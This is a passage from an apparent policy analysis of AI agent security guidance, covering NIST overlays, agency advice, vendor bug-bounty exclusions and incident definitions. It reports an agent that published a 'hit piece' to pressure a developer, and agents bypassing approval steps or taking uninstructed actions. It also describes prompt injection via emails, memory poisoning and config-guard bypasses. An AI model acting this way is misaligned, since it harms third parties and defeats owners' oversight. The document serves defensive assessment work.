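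Two security companies, Astrix and Cequence, co-wrote the guides. Sander (2026), in *Securing LLMs, AI Agents, and MCP*, reports that his employer, Astrix, was the principal author of the agent guide and contributed to the MCP guide. Astrix specialises in securing the keys, tokens and service accounts that agents use to log in, and Sander advises readers to start by listing their agents and those credentials. This advice suits Astrix's business, but it is sound, and inventories of hardware and software were already the first two CIS Controls. Any commercial influence on the guides probably affected their emphasis more than their correctness.

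*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, May 2026) is advice from six government agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK to governments, critical infrastructure operators and industry. It is not regulation, and its disclaimer rejects responsibility for any loss from relying on it.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, published *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* on 3 June 2026 as a preliminary overview for developers, deployers and users. It mostly describes what some developers already do, such as offering a "logged out" mode in which an agent works without the user's credentials. The founders sell many of the models and harnesses it discusses, so it is a good guide to current practice but a doubtful source for rules that would be expensive for them.

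### What NIST has and has not finished

NIST is planning control overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for multi-agent systems. *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel* defines an overlay as a fully specified set of controls, derived by tailoring a baseline. Many controls in NIST's general catalogue have blanks, such as a time limit, that an overlay can fill in. An assessor could then check a product against an exact value.

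Neither agent overlay exists yet, even as a draft. On 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* still listed both as proposed use cases. The only outline available, NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026), is for predictive AI, which Campus Technology's *NIST Proposes New Cybersecurity Guidelines for AI Systems* (2025) describes as systems used in business and finance. NIST had hoped to publish a first draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, and it is working on one use case at a time. Federal agencies must apply NIST's ordinary baselines to their own systems, but NIST says no organisation has to use the AI overlays.

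A separate overlay for multi-agent systems makes sense. The six agencies describe a purchasing agent whose output other agents come to trust without checking. An attacker who takes over one minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took those actions.

NIST has made more progress on agent identity. In February 2026 it published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which received more than 600 responses. On 27 October, three NIST staff and Tom Clancy of MITRE published ten design tenets, summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Under the tenets, every agent has its own identity, separate from that of the person it works for and traceable to whoever launched it. Its access is minimal, temporary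 and revocable. Policies outside the agent determine what it may do, people intervene when the stakes are higher, and a tamper-evident record shows what the agent did.

The ten tenets are for government agencies and companies that deploy agents, and for the bodies that write identity standards. They were published in a blog post and have no legal force. NIST accepts that existing standards and technology cannot fully satisfy all ten, and it plans a practice guide with working examples built from commercial products. Until that guide appears, an assessor should check that another product could meet a tenet before failing a product on it.

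A change of vocabulary may confuse readers looking for these documents. President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, directed federal agencies to write "super intelligence" (SI) instead of "artificial intelligence". MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that SI covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, and that agencies don't have to revise older documents. An "SI agent" in a new NIST document is therefore an ordinary AI agent, whatever its capabilities.

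NIST's overlay project changed its abbreviation from COSAiS to COSIS, and CAISI also has a new name. The new names did not bring new obligations. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists guidelines, voluntary standards and agreements with developers among the centre's tasks. The incident-response practices that three US agencies published in October are also voluntary, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

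### How precise are the requirements?

The table rates each requirement as absent, general or checkable (precise enough to test, like the rule about the payroll file). The CIS column is based on CIS's and Sander's descriptions of the guides, which do not mention sandboxing. The last column combines the tenets with an earlier post in the same series, NIST's *Back to the Future*. NIST's agent overlays have no column because every entry would be "absent".

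| Subject | CIS guides | Six agencies | Frontier Model Forum | NIST on identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Checkable: list all models, agents, MCP servers and credentials | Checkable: keep a register and refuse unlisted agents | Absent | General |
| Agent identity | General | Checkable: each agent has its own keys or certificates | Absent | Checkable: each agent has its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it |
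| Least privilege | General | Checkable: credentials expire when the job ends | General | Checkable: access is temporary and revocable |
| Tool approval | Checkable: only listed tools | Checkable: only listed tools and versions | General | General |
| Sandboxing | Not mentioned | General | General | General |
| Input checks | General | General | General | Absent |
| Logging | General | Checkable: log tool use and results where agents cannot write | General | Checkable: the agent cannot alter the record |
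| Human approval | General | Checkable: approval before named actions, such as deleting critical records | General | General |
| Supply chain | General | Checkable: keep a register of outside components | General | Absent |
| Testing | General | General | General | Absent |

The guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners is the most precise, with checkable requirements on seven of the ten subjects. It is also the longest, with more than 100 recommended practices in no order of priority. Some are easy, such as keeping a register of agents. Others are far beyond what a small firm can do, such as making each agent prove cryptographically that it is running unmodified code. Treating the whole list as a minimum would be unrealistic. CIS's implementation groups handle this problem better because they sort safeguards by priority.

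When the current baselines cover sandboxing, input checks and testing, they state the requirements only in general terms. This is a serious gap, especially for sandboxing, because a checkable rule would not be hard to write. For example, a rule could require that a harmless command run by the agent fails to open a file outside its working folder and fails to reach an outside address.

A checkable rule for testing is harder to write. Neither the six agencies nor the Forum sets a maximum attack success rate. The agencies' reason is that evaluation methods are still immature, can give different results after small changes in wording, and only partly reflect real installations. That is a good reason not to set one limit for every agent, but a baseline could still require each firm to choose its own limit before the test and record the test conditions.

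According to Sander, the CIS guides repeatedly state that a model's output is "never an authorization signal". If the assistant's model writes that the owner has approved a message, the framework must not accept this as approval and must instead look for a record created by the owner's own action. An assessor can test this by submitting a tool call that falsely claims approval in one of its arguments. The guides also treat the developer's standing instructions as configuration, so changing them needs the same review as changing any other security setting.

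The six agencies require a permission check on every request because an agent checked only at start-up can keep using access it should have lost. This requirement would address the fault that Novee's researcher found in three coding agents.

The documents differ on human approval. The agencies want approval before any high-impact action, with designers or operators, not the agent, deciding which actions those are. The Frontier Model Forum warns that prompts people click through may create an "illusion of oversight". NIST compares such prompts to the login notifications that attackers send repeatedly until a tired user accepts one. It points instead to "flight plans", in which a person approves an outline of the whole task in advance. This fits the evidence from Claude Code, whose users reject plans far more often than single requests, though a person approving a plan at the start cannot know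 what a supplier's email will contain.

### The printer assistant under the strictest rules

Least privilege, tool approval, logging and human approval appear in all four columns. If the owner adopted the strictest version of each, the printer assistant would change as follows:

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The assistant uses the owner's login indefinitely | It has its own account, limited to the task's data, and the credentials expire when the task ends |
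| Tool approval | It can call every function in its connectors, including ones that arrive in updates | It can call only listed tools in listed versions |
| Logging | It keeps whatever records the framework happens to produce | A separate log, which it cannot change, holds every tool call and result |
| Human approval | It never has to pause | It pauses before a web request or an outside message |

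Most of the printer request would work as before. The assistant could still read the supplier's email, find the contract and calculate the increase. A planted instruction to search the payroll folder would fail because the assistant's account could not open that folder. If the company behind the file-search server released a new version, the assistant would stop using the tool until somebody had reviewed the update. This would have protected users of the imitation Postmark server if the reviewer had noticed the malicious change.

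A separate identity would also make the log more useful. The mail server now records that the owner wrote to Maria. It would instead record that the assistant wrote to her on the owner's behalf. If the message turned out to be wrong, the owner could trace it to the web page the assistant had read.

Human approval is the most awkward change. The agencies list outbound network traffic among the actions that need approval. On a literal reading, the owner would have to approve the web request in round 2 and, if an outside company runs the firm's email, the message in round 5. A firm that checked 25 suppliers this way would face 50 prompts, and people in Anthropic's study rarely refused a dangerous command after that many. The owner could reduce the number by approving messages to colleagues in advance, which seems compatible with the purpose of the rule. The web request should still need approval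 each time, because the address can contain private data.

The agencies go further than the other authors by recommending agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A contract with the firm's prices is probably sensitive, and the owner's inbox almost certainly is, so an owner who followed this advice would not connect the assistant to either and would have to compare the prices by hand. The advice is defensible for a power station or a ministry, but it seems too strict for a small firm that has made the other changes, and a firm that already depends on such an assistant is likely to ignore it. The detailed rules are more useful to that firm than this general warning.

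With all of this in place, the supplier's page could still mislead the assistant about the contract. To catch such errors, the agencies recommend checking the critical parts of an agent's output against more than one source. Maria could do this by opening the contract herself.

### Builders and deployers

The owner could not make all these changes alone. The deployer chooses the folder and the list of tools, but expiring credentials, a complete log and a pause before an action are available only if the framework's developers have built them. If a framework accepts only a permanent access key, the owner cannot follow the rule on temporary access. Such keys are common because they are the quickest way to get an agent running. NIST points out that they do not prove who is using them, and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

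A baseline needs paired rules, one for the framework and one for the deployer. The framework must be able to restrict file access by task, and the deployer must set the restriction. The framework must also record every tool call, and the deployer must store the record where the agent cannot change it. If an assessment doesn't separate the two kinds of rules, a good framework can fail because its deployer was careless, or a careful deployer can fail because the framework lacks a feature that only its maintainers can add.

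The six agencies divide their advice roughly by audience. Design practices are mainly for developers, development practices are for developers and vendors, and deployment and operation practices are for vendors and operators, such as the small firm's owner. CIS writes mostly for enterprises that run agents, so its guides are more useful to deployers than to framework designers.

### Who is responsible for insecure defaults?

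Responsibility for default settings is split between these groups. The agencies place their section on secure defaults under deployment, where the main audience is vendors and operators. They also tell developers and vendors to build in fail-safe defaults and to switch logging on from the start. Both pieces of guidance address vendors, so a company that sells a finished agent carries much of the responsibility. But an open-source framework may have no vendor. If the owner downloads and installs OpenClaw, there are only maintainers and an operator, and each can read the guidance as mainly addressing the other.

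The Forum's brief is less helpful. It describes agent security as a responsibility shared among developers, deployers, providers of tools and harnesses, third parties that agents interact with, and users. It lists actions for developers and deployers, but only defines tool and harness providers. It also states, correctly, that the damage from a failure grows with the permissions a user has granted. However, a user who has accepted the default settings may not know what those permissions are.

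The strongest reason to hold framework makers responsible is that they choose the default settings for everybody, and most people never change them. The makers also know what each setting does. Semantic Kernel's optional protection for uploads and OpenClaw's optional sandbox both rely on the owner finding the setting and understanding why it matters.

Strict defaults protect beginners, who have no reason to look for security settings, and experienced users can relax them in a minute. Makers can object that they do not know how people will use their software, and that strict defaults may annoy users into disabling every protection at once. These are fair objections to making strict settings permanent, but they do not justify loose defaults.

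It seems reasonable to hold the maker responsible for the default settings and the deployer responsible for changing them, as long as the maker explains what each change permits. An assessor can check the defaults by installing the framework without altering any settings, then trying to connect without logging in, to call a tool that is not on the approved list, and to have a command read a file outside the working folder. All three attempts must fail. An unmodified OpenClaw installation would presumably fail the third test, because its commands run directly on the host.

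The rule should also cover tools meant for quick experiments, such as AutoGen Studio, even though it would make them less convenient to use, because AutoJack reached developers' own laptops, where credentials and source code are often kept.

### Adapt the old controls or write new ones?

The baselines differ on how much of agent security is new. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to handle it within their existing security programmes, because agents still run on ordinary software, hardware and networks. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, argues that existing frameworks remain relevant but need extending for agents. AWS has a commercial interest in customers adopting agents quickly, but NIST, which has no such product to sell, reached much the same view. NIST notes that shared passwords, permanent keys and excessive access have been problems in identity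 systems for decades.

Another argument for applying the old controls to agents is practical. Firms already have staff, software and auditors for those controls, and a separate set of rules for agents would compete for their time. The evidence on flaws also supports this approach, since Ma and colleagues found that most published vulnerabilities in AI software were unrelated to language models.

Frontier Model Forum argues the opposite, that agents create problems existing frameworks were not designed to address. Its example is NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, first released in 2014. This is weak evidence, because NIST has since revised the framework and the same brief lists it among those that remain relevant for infrastructure. The Forum's argument about identity is better. Common login standards such as OAuth 2.0 are designed for applications that behave predictably and act for one known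 person or machine. The printer assistant acts for its owner while reading text from a supplier who may be trying to direct it.

Some controls are new, such as CaMeL, a design described by the Forum that turns the user's request into a small program before the agent acts. For the printer request, the program might fetch the supplier's email, extract the new price, compare it with the contract and write to Maria. Text in the email could supply a price, but it could not add a step that forwards the contract to a stranger. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and refuses actions that break its policy. This is more dependable than asking a model to recognise hostile text, but a supplier could still give a false price, and somebody has to write the policy.

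Everyone in the debate wants to keep access control, logging and isolation, so they disagree less than they seem to. New controls are needed mainly where text can act as an instruction. These controls track where the text came from, limit what enters memory, and measure how often attacks succeed. An overlay is a sensible way to add them because it leaves the older controls in place.

However, an overlay assumes that the older controls are already in place. NIST's outline for predictive AI assumes that an organisation has implemented the baseline for moderate-impact systems, although NIST invites other suggestions. Many small firms have not implemented that baseline. If the agent overlays make the same assumption, the printer assistant's owner could meet every added requirement and still lack the separate accounts and protected logs that those requirements depend on.

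## What do security assessments leave out?

A small firm that buys a ready-made assistant cannot inspect most of what the baselines ask about, so it depends on what the vendor publishes. Most vendors publish little about security, and what they publish often covers the model but not the tools and permissions around it.

### What developers disclose

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues documented 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. They began with 95 candidates and kept products that handle general tasks with little supervision, need no programming to set up, and are either popular or made by a major developer. Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields per agent from public documents, without testing the agents, and at least one other person checked each entry. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive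 comments.

The researchers found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about third-party testing for 23. Only four had a system card (a developer's report on tests and risks) for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. A system card for the underlying model is a poor substitute because it cannot show what the model will do with a particular firm's email and files.

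Eight of the 45 fields concerned safety, including sandboxing, outside testing and known incidents. The researchers found no information for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with about 8% of the other entries. Agents for business workflows had the most gaps, at 66%, even though firms connect them to customer records.

Some of the paper's counts are incomplete or inconsistent. Of the 30 agents, it reports third-party testing for three and no information for 23, which leaves four unexplained. HubSpot's agents may be one of the four, since a security company tried to break into them but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results. The paper also gives two different counts of agents with dedicated system cards, four in one passage and two in another.

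Staufer and colleagues mark an entry "None found" when they find no public information and reserve "None" for a confirmed absence. Developers may therefore have tested some of the 25 agents thoroughly and kept the results private. Staufer made a stronger claim in Free Malaysia Today's *Crucial safety info missing on AI ‘agents’* (2026), saying that evaluation in an agent's actual context is "not currently done outside of the very big AI companies". He may be right, but the index cannot confirm this because it covers only public documents.

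Developers have good reason to withhold the details of attacks that still work, but that doesn't justify hiding whether anyone tested the agent. They can publish the test's date, the version tested, the tester's name and the list of tools covered without helping an attacker, so leaving out these basic facts is a defect. They can also show the full report to customers who agree to keep it confidential.

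The Index also excludes development frameworks such as LangChain and CrewAI because they need programming. It doesn't include OpenClaw, which was only a few weeks old at the cutoff. The figures therefore describe finished products, and the frameworks underneath could be better or worse documented.

More recent reports do not show whether disclosure has improved for the 25 agents without published safety results. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) reports that the average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, but that index covers models rather than agents. Tech Times' *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (2026) describes a review of 100 agents in production, of which only 11% withstood a single hostile document. This suggests that outsiders can test agents even when vendors publish no results, though such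 a pass rate depends heavily on the document and on each agent's permissions. At least one of the largest developers has improved its disclosure, since Anthropic's September system card gives separate attack success rates for coding, graphical interfaces and other tool use.

### Reports that do not count as vulnerabilities

A researcher can find a real weakness, report it and still leave no trace in the public record. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reproduces four makers' replies to a team that had reported prompt injection attacks:

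- Cline, which makes a coding agent, accepted that the risk exists and said it would consider warnings or guardrails.
- Cursor, another coding agent's maker, said its bug bounty excludes prompt injection, including requests to copy code from an untrusted source.
- OpenAI's bounty programme excludes the content of prompts and responses unless there is a further security effect that it can verify directly.
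- OpenClaw closed the report because the attack began with a trusted user installing an attacker's skill.

OpenClaw's *Security Policy* tells readers to assume that hostile text can manipulate the model. OpenClaw relies on logins, tool rules, sandboxing and approvals to contain the effects. On that view, showing that a hostile email changed the model's behaviour only confirms an assumption. OpenClaw also gives low priority to reports without a demonstrated impact and a suggested fix, because it receives so many findings from AI scanners.

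GitHub draws a similar line for Copilot, its coding assistant. A report qualifies if it shows a concrete effect, such as data leaking from another customer's project or an action that skipped a required confirmation. Harm from a change the user accepted does not qualify, because "Copilot proposes; you decide." This rule assigns responsibility fairly, but it excludes a common cause of harm, since most people in Anthropic's coding study approved a clearly dangerous command.

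Some exclusions are harder to defend. OpenClaw treats its memory files as trusted, and its maintainers reject reports in which an attacker writes to those files and the agent later reads the text back. They argue that anyone who can edit the files already controls the computer. But an agent can write to its own memory after reading a stranger's email, so the stranger doesn't need access to the computer. A report that demonstrates this attack deserves a review even if the maintainers cannot fix the model.

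Microsoft rates prompt injection by what it achieves. Suppose a supplier's email makes the printer assistant send the contract to a stranger, using a messaging tool that the owner had allowed to run without approval. If each maker applied its published rules to this case, the results would probably be:

| Maker | What its rules look for | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | A bypass of a login, policy, approval or sandbox | Closed, because the assistant had permission to send messages |
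| GitHub | A concrete effect, such as skipping a required confirmation | Uncertain, because the owner required no confirmation |
| Microsoft | The effect on another user and how many clicks it needed | Critical, because the email stole data without any click |

The contract is equally lost in every row. A comparison of the three makers' vulnerability counts would therefore partly compare their rules.

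Exclusions also distort average severity scores, because a closed report gets no score. For example, researchers might report six file-path faults that each score 6 and four prompt injection attacks that would each score 9. If the maker accepts all ten, the average is 7.2. If it accepts only the file-path faults, the average is 6.0, and the same software appears to have fewer and less severe flaws.

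Some context flaws count as vulnerabilities even under OpenClaw's policy. Suwansathit and colleagues describe four advisories about text that reached the model from places nobody had thought of as input, such as Slack channel details and file paths.

The exclusion is reasonable in a list of fixes, but it becomes a defect when a vendor or buyer uses the list to estimate risk. Adding the number of reports closed for each reason and a measured attack success rate for the default installation would fill most of the gap.

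### Actions that nobody instructed

Most of the tests described so far assume an outside attacker. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents that an agent causes by itself. According to National Law Review, the document defines an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed it, so the definition excludes incidents caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor.

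The same outcome can fall on either side of this line. If the printer assistant sends the contract to an outside address, the cause determines which kind of assessment would have looked for it:

| Why the contract went out | Prompt injection test | October practices |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in the supplier's email directed it | Covered | Excluded |
| The assistant got around the approval step to finish faster | Not covered | Covered |
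| The assistant chose the wrong contact, against the owner's rule | Not covered | Covered if the action was significant |
| The owner's request was ambiguous and no rule forbade the message | Not covered | Unclear, because the definition includes implicit policies |

An investigator may not know which row applies, because the log will show the same message to the same address in each case. Repeating the task may not help, because an agent can behave differently the second time. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop raised this difficulty. The October practices include keeping tool calls, rejected actions and records of the agent's reasoning. A deployer should also keep the emails and pages the agent read, because without them nobody can tell whether the agent followed planted text or made an ordinary mistake.

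The exclusion makes sense as a division of work, because attacks and spontaneous failures need different remedies and ordinary incident guidance already covers attacks. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering the same split when it updates that guidance, with one part for cybersecurity incidents and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. But two sets of rules can each exclude the same case. If an OpenClaw user's agent obeys a hostile email, that is neither a vulnerability under OpenClaw's policy nor a control incident under the October definition. It may still be a cybersecurity incident, but someone has to record it as one.

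A deployer can close this gap by testing the same agent on two sets of tasks, one containing hostile text and the other containing only obstacles, such as an expired password or a missing file. In the second set, the tester would check whether the agent stays within its limits when it cannot finish. An incident form that allows "cause unknown" would also help, since forcing a choice between attack and malfunction produces false statistics.

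The intended audience also limits the guidance. CISA, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, singles out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards and other high-risk, non-public systems. Much of the advice would also suit an ordinary deployment, including the use of canaries (decoys that reveal when an agent has left its permitted area), but a firm with one assistant does not have the staff to follow all ten practices.

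Security assessments are not written for outside organisations that an agent happens to affect. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that four laboratories disclosed between July and October 2026. About half reached an outside party, and none of those parties was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The co-founder's own tally is over 80 incidents, but he does not list them, so the lower figure is safer to use.

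He also points out that the practices list the model, harness, host and network as places to monitor, but not the accounts and access tokens an agent uses to act on other people's systems. He sells security services, but the criticism is fair, because an affected firm can see which account changed its records but not what happened inside a laboratory's harness.

Late notification makes affected parties' logs more important. In the disclosed cases, detection or notification sometimes took from 72 days to about four months, and many firms delete such logs after 90 days. The practices call for laboratories to notify affected parties, so focusing on laboratories is a reasonable start. But the lack of guidance for the affected parties themselves is a defect, because their logs would provide the missing evidence.

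### The installed agent and the tested agent

A test applies to one configuration, and a maker's documentation can be inconsistent about which configuration is the default. OpenClaw's security programme page says that the software by default denies commands outside an approved list and asks the user about them. Its trust-model documentation says that commands run on the host without approval prompts by default, which OpenClaw calls intentional. The pages probably describe different versions. An assessor who relied on the first could assume that an installation has a safeguard it lacks.

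Security assessments leave out tests of the settings each customer chose, which is reasonable because vendors cannot foresee and test them all. HubSpot's agents, for example, require approval for actions by default, but a customer can let an agent run in the background without approval whenever a record changes. HubSpot's customers cannot inspect the model. Only the customer can arrange a test of its own settings, but the vendor could make this much easier by supplying the test tasks.

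The number of tool combinations grows faster than anyone can test them. An assistant with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 groups of three, before counting the order in which it uses them. Testing them all would waste effort because most are harmless, but testing each tool alone misses cases like the coding agents whose individually safe decisions combined to leak secrets. A tester can start with the combinations that complete the lethal trifecta.

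Academic research has a similar gap. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds dealt mainly with attacks on what the model reads, such as prompt injection. Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with what the agent does, including tool misuse, code injection and sandbox escapes. The reviewers rated the papers an average of 4.1 out of 5 for stating clearly what the attacker can do, but 2.9 for applying to the real world.

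These shares probably exaggerate the imbalance. The review gave each paper one primary category, so it may have counted a study in which prompt injection leads to tool misuse under prompt injection alone. It also stops in 2025, before most of the work on fuzzing MCP servers and tracing chains of tools. Still, if researchers mostly study how attacks enter a system, they will know less about the damage that follows, and deployers need evidence about both.

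Tests of several agents working together are rarer and harder to interpret. In one case from *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a person who did not own an agent tried to make it spread planted instructions to other agents on a simulated social network. The agent did not comply, even after more than 14 variations of one approach. This is encouraging evidence about that agent, but it is weak evidence of what would have happened if one agent had complied, since the others might have trusted a message from a fellow agent more than one from a stranger. Omitting multi-agent tests is reasonable for a firm with one assistant but a defect for a firm whose agents pass work to each other. A useful test would replace one agent's output with harmful instructions and record how far they spread.

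A check that was adequate when developers wrote it can also become inadequate as the software changes. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* describes a list of settings that the model must not change. As OpenClaw gained settings, the maintainers did not add all the sensitive ones to the list, so a manipulated model could change some that affected commands and network connections. OpenClaw accepted the report because these changes crossed a security boundary. A test of the original settings could have passed, and still be correct for that version, even though the installed product later became less safe.

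Assessors cannot test future versions, but they can include a version number and an expiry condition in the report so that readers can tell when it stops applying. The owner of the printer assistant could repeat the short checks after every update to the model, the framework, a skill or a connector, and run the longer prompt injection test only after larger changes.

### Harm to people who never chose the agent

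Security assessments usually cover risks to the person or firm running the agent. Free Malaysia Today reports a case in which the victim was someone else, a software developer named Scott Shambaugh. He said an AI agent had published a "hit piece" about him to pressure him into accepting its changes to an open-source project. An anonymous person who claimed to own the agent said they had given it only general instructions to contribute to such projects.

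An ordinary assessment might have found nothing wrong with that agent. The agent could have kept its owner's passwords safe, resisted every hostile email and still damaged a stranger's reputation with a publishing tool it was allowed to use. A baseline could require approval for public statements about named people, as it does for payments.

People who deal with an agent may also struggle to find out whose it is. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents had no documented default of disclosing that they are AI. Seven published stable technical identifiers that a website could use to recognise them, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. Only ChatGPT Agent cryptographically signed its web requests, which lets a website confirm where they came from.

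The owner's assessor cannot predict every stranger an agent might affect, but those strangers should still be able to identify the agent and complain about it. Signed requests would help them identify it, and a public contact address would let them report harm that never appears in the owner's logs.

### Scans, attempts and confirmed compromises

A vulnerability shows that an attack could happen. Evidence about actual attacks varies in strength, but news reports often use the word "exploited" however strong the evidence is.

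A scan shows that someone, perhaps a criminal, a researcher or a company that maps the internet, looked for a reachable server, and it does no damage. An attempt shows that someone sent an attack, but the target may have been patched or switched off, or it may have been a decoy. Confirming a compromise requires evidence from the affected system, such as a changed file, a stolen key in use elsewhere or a command that the owner never ran.

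The cases MITRE catalogued show why the difference matters. Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of open OpenClaw control panels, which shows that they were exposed but not that criminals also reached them. The instructions added to Amazon Q were a real attack, but Amazon said they did not run. The imitation Postmark server did copy its users' email, though its weekly download count does not show how many people lost anything.

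Larger collections mix these levels. Staufer and colleagues list eight of their 30 agents as having known incidents or reported security concerns, which could mean anything from a researcher's demonstration to a theft. Help Net Security reports that the AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The database covers all kinds of AI and includes mistakes and misuse, so the increase does not measure growth in attacks on agents.

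Few confirmed compromises are made public, understandably, because victims may not notice an attack, and those who do have legal and commercial reasons to say little. The problem is reports that don't specify their level of evidence. A useful incident report would include the software version and settings, whether the attacker's action succeeded, and the log or other trace that proves it. Readers could then count scans separately from thefts.

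### Flaws without a denominator

Even a perfect list of confirmed compromises would not give the risk to one owner. That requires a denominator, the number of installations that could have suffered the same attack:

risk per installation = installations compromised in a period ÷ installations exposed in that period.

A framework with more published flaws can be safer to run. Suppose one framework has 400 published flaws and 100,000 exposed installations, while another has four flaws and 1,000 exposed installations. If attackers compromise ten installations of each in a year, the risk to an owner is 0.01% for the first framework and 1% for the second. The first framework's risk might be lower because researchers found its flaws early and its users installed the fixes.

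Published totals rarely come with such a denominator. Downloads are a poor substitute, as with LangGraph, and GitHub stars include people who never installed the software. Maintainers of an open-source project may reasonably choose not to collect data from users' computers, to protect their privacy. Scans can count servers that answer on the public internet, but they miss agents behind a firewall, including those that read hostile email.

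The right denominator also depends on the flaw. For Semantic Kernel's search fault, it would be the agents that used the vulnerable version with the in-memory database and default filter and could receive an attacker's text. Counting every Semantic Kernel installation would make the risk look too small. For an exposed control panel, it would be the installations that strangers can reach. OpenClaw excludes exposure to the public internet from its vulnerability reports because it tells users not to set up the software that way. That rule is sensible for deciding what to patch, but estimating risk requires knowing how many users ignore the advice.

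Laboratory disclosures also leave out the number of agent runs. Thirty incidents in four months could be alarming if they came from a thousand runs, but much less so if they came from a billion. Laboratories run these systems themselves, so they could publish the number of runs, broken down by the tools available and the level of supervision. Withholding this figure is a defect, and privacy is a weaker excuse for laboratories than for an open-source project.

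Makers of downloadable frameworks could ask volunteers to report their version and main security settings, but not their messages or files. Hosting companies could publish totals for the agents they run. Neither would be a random sample, but a rough denominator with its limits stated would be more useful than another count of flaws. Within the firm, the printer assistant's owner can already record mistaken messages and blocked tool calls per thousand tasks.
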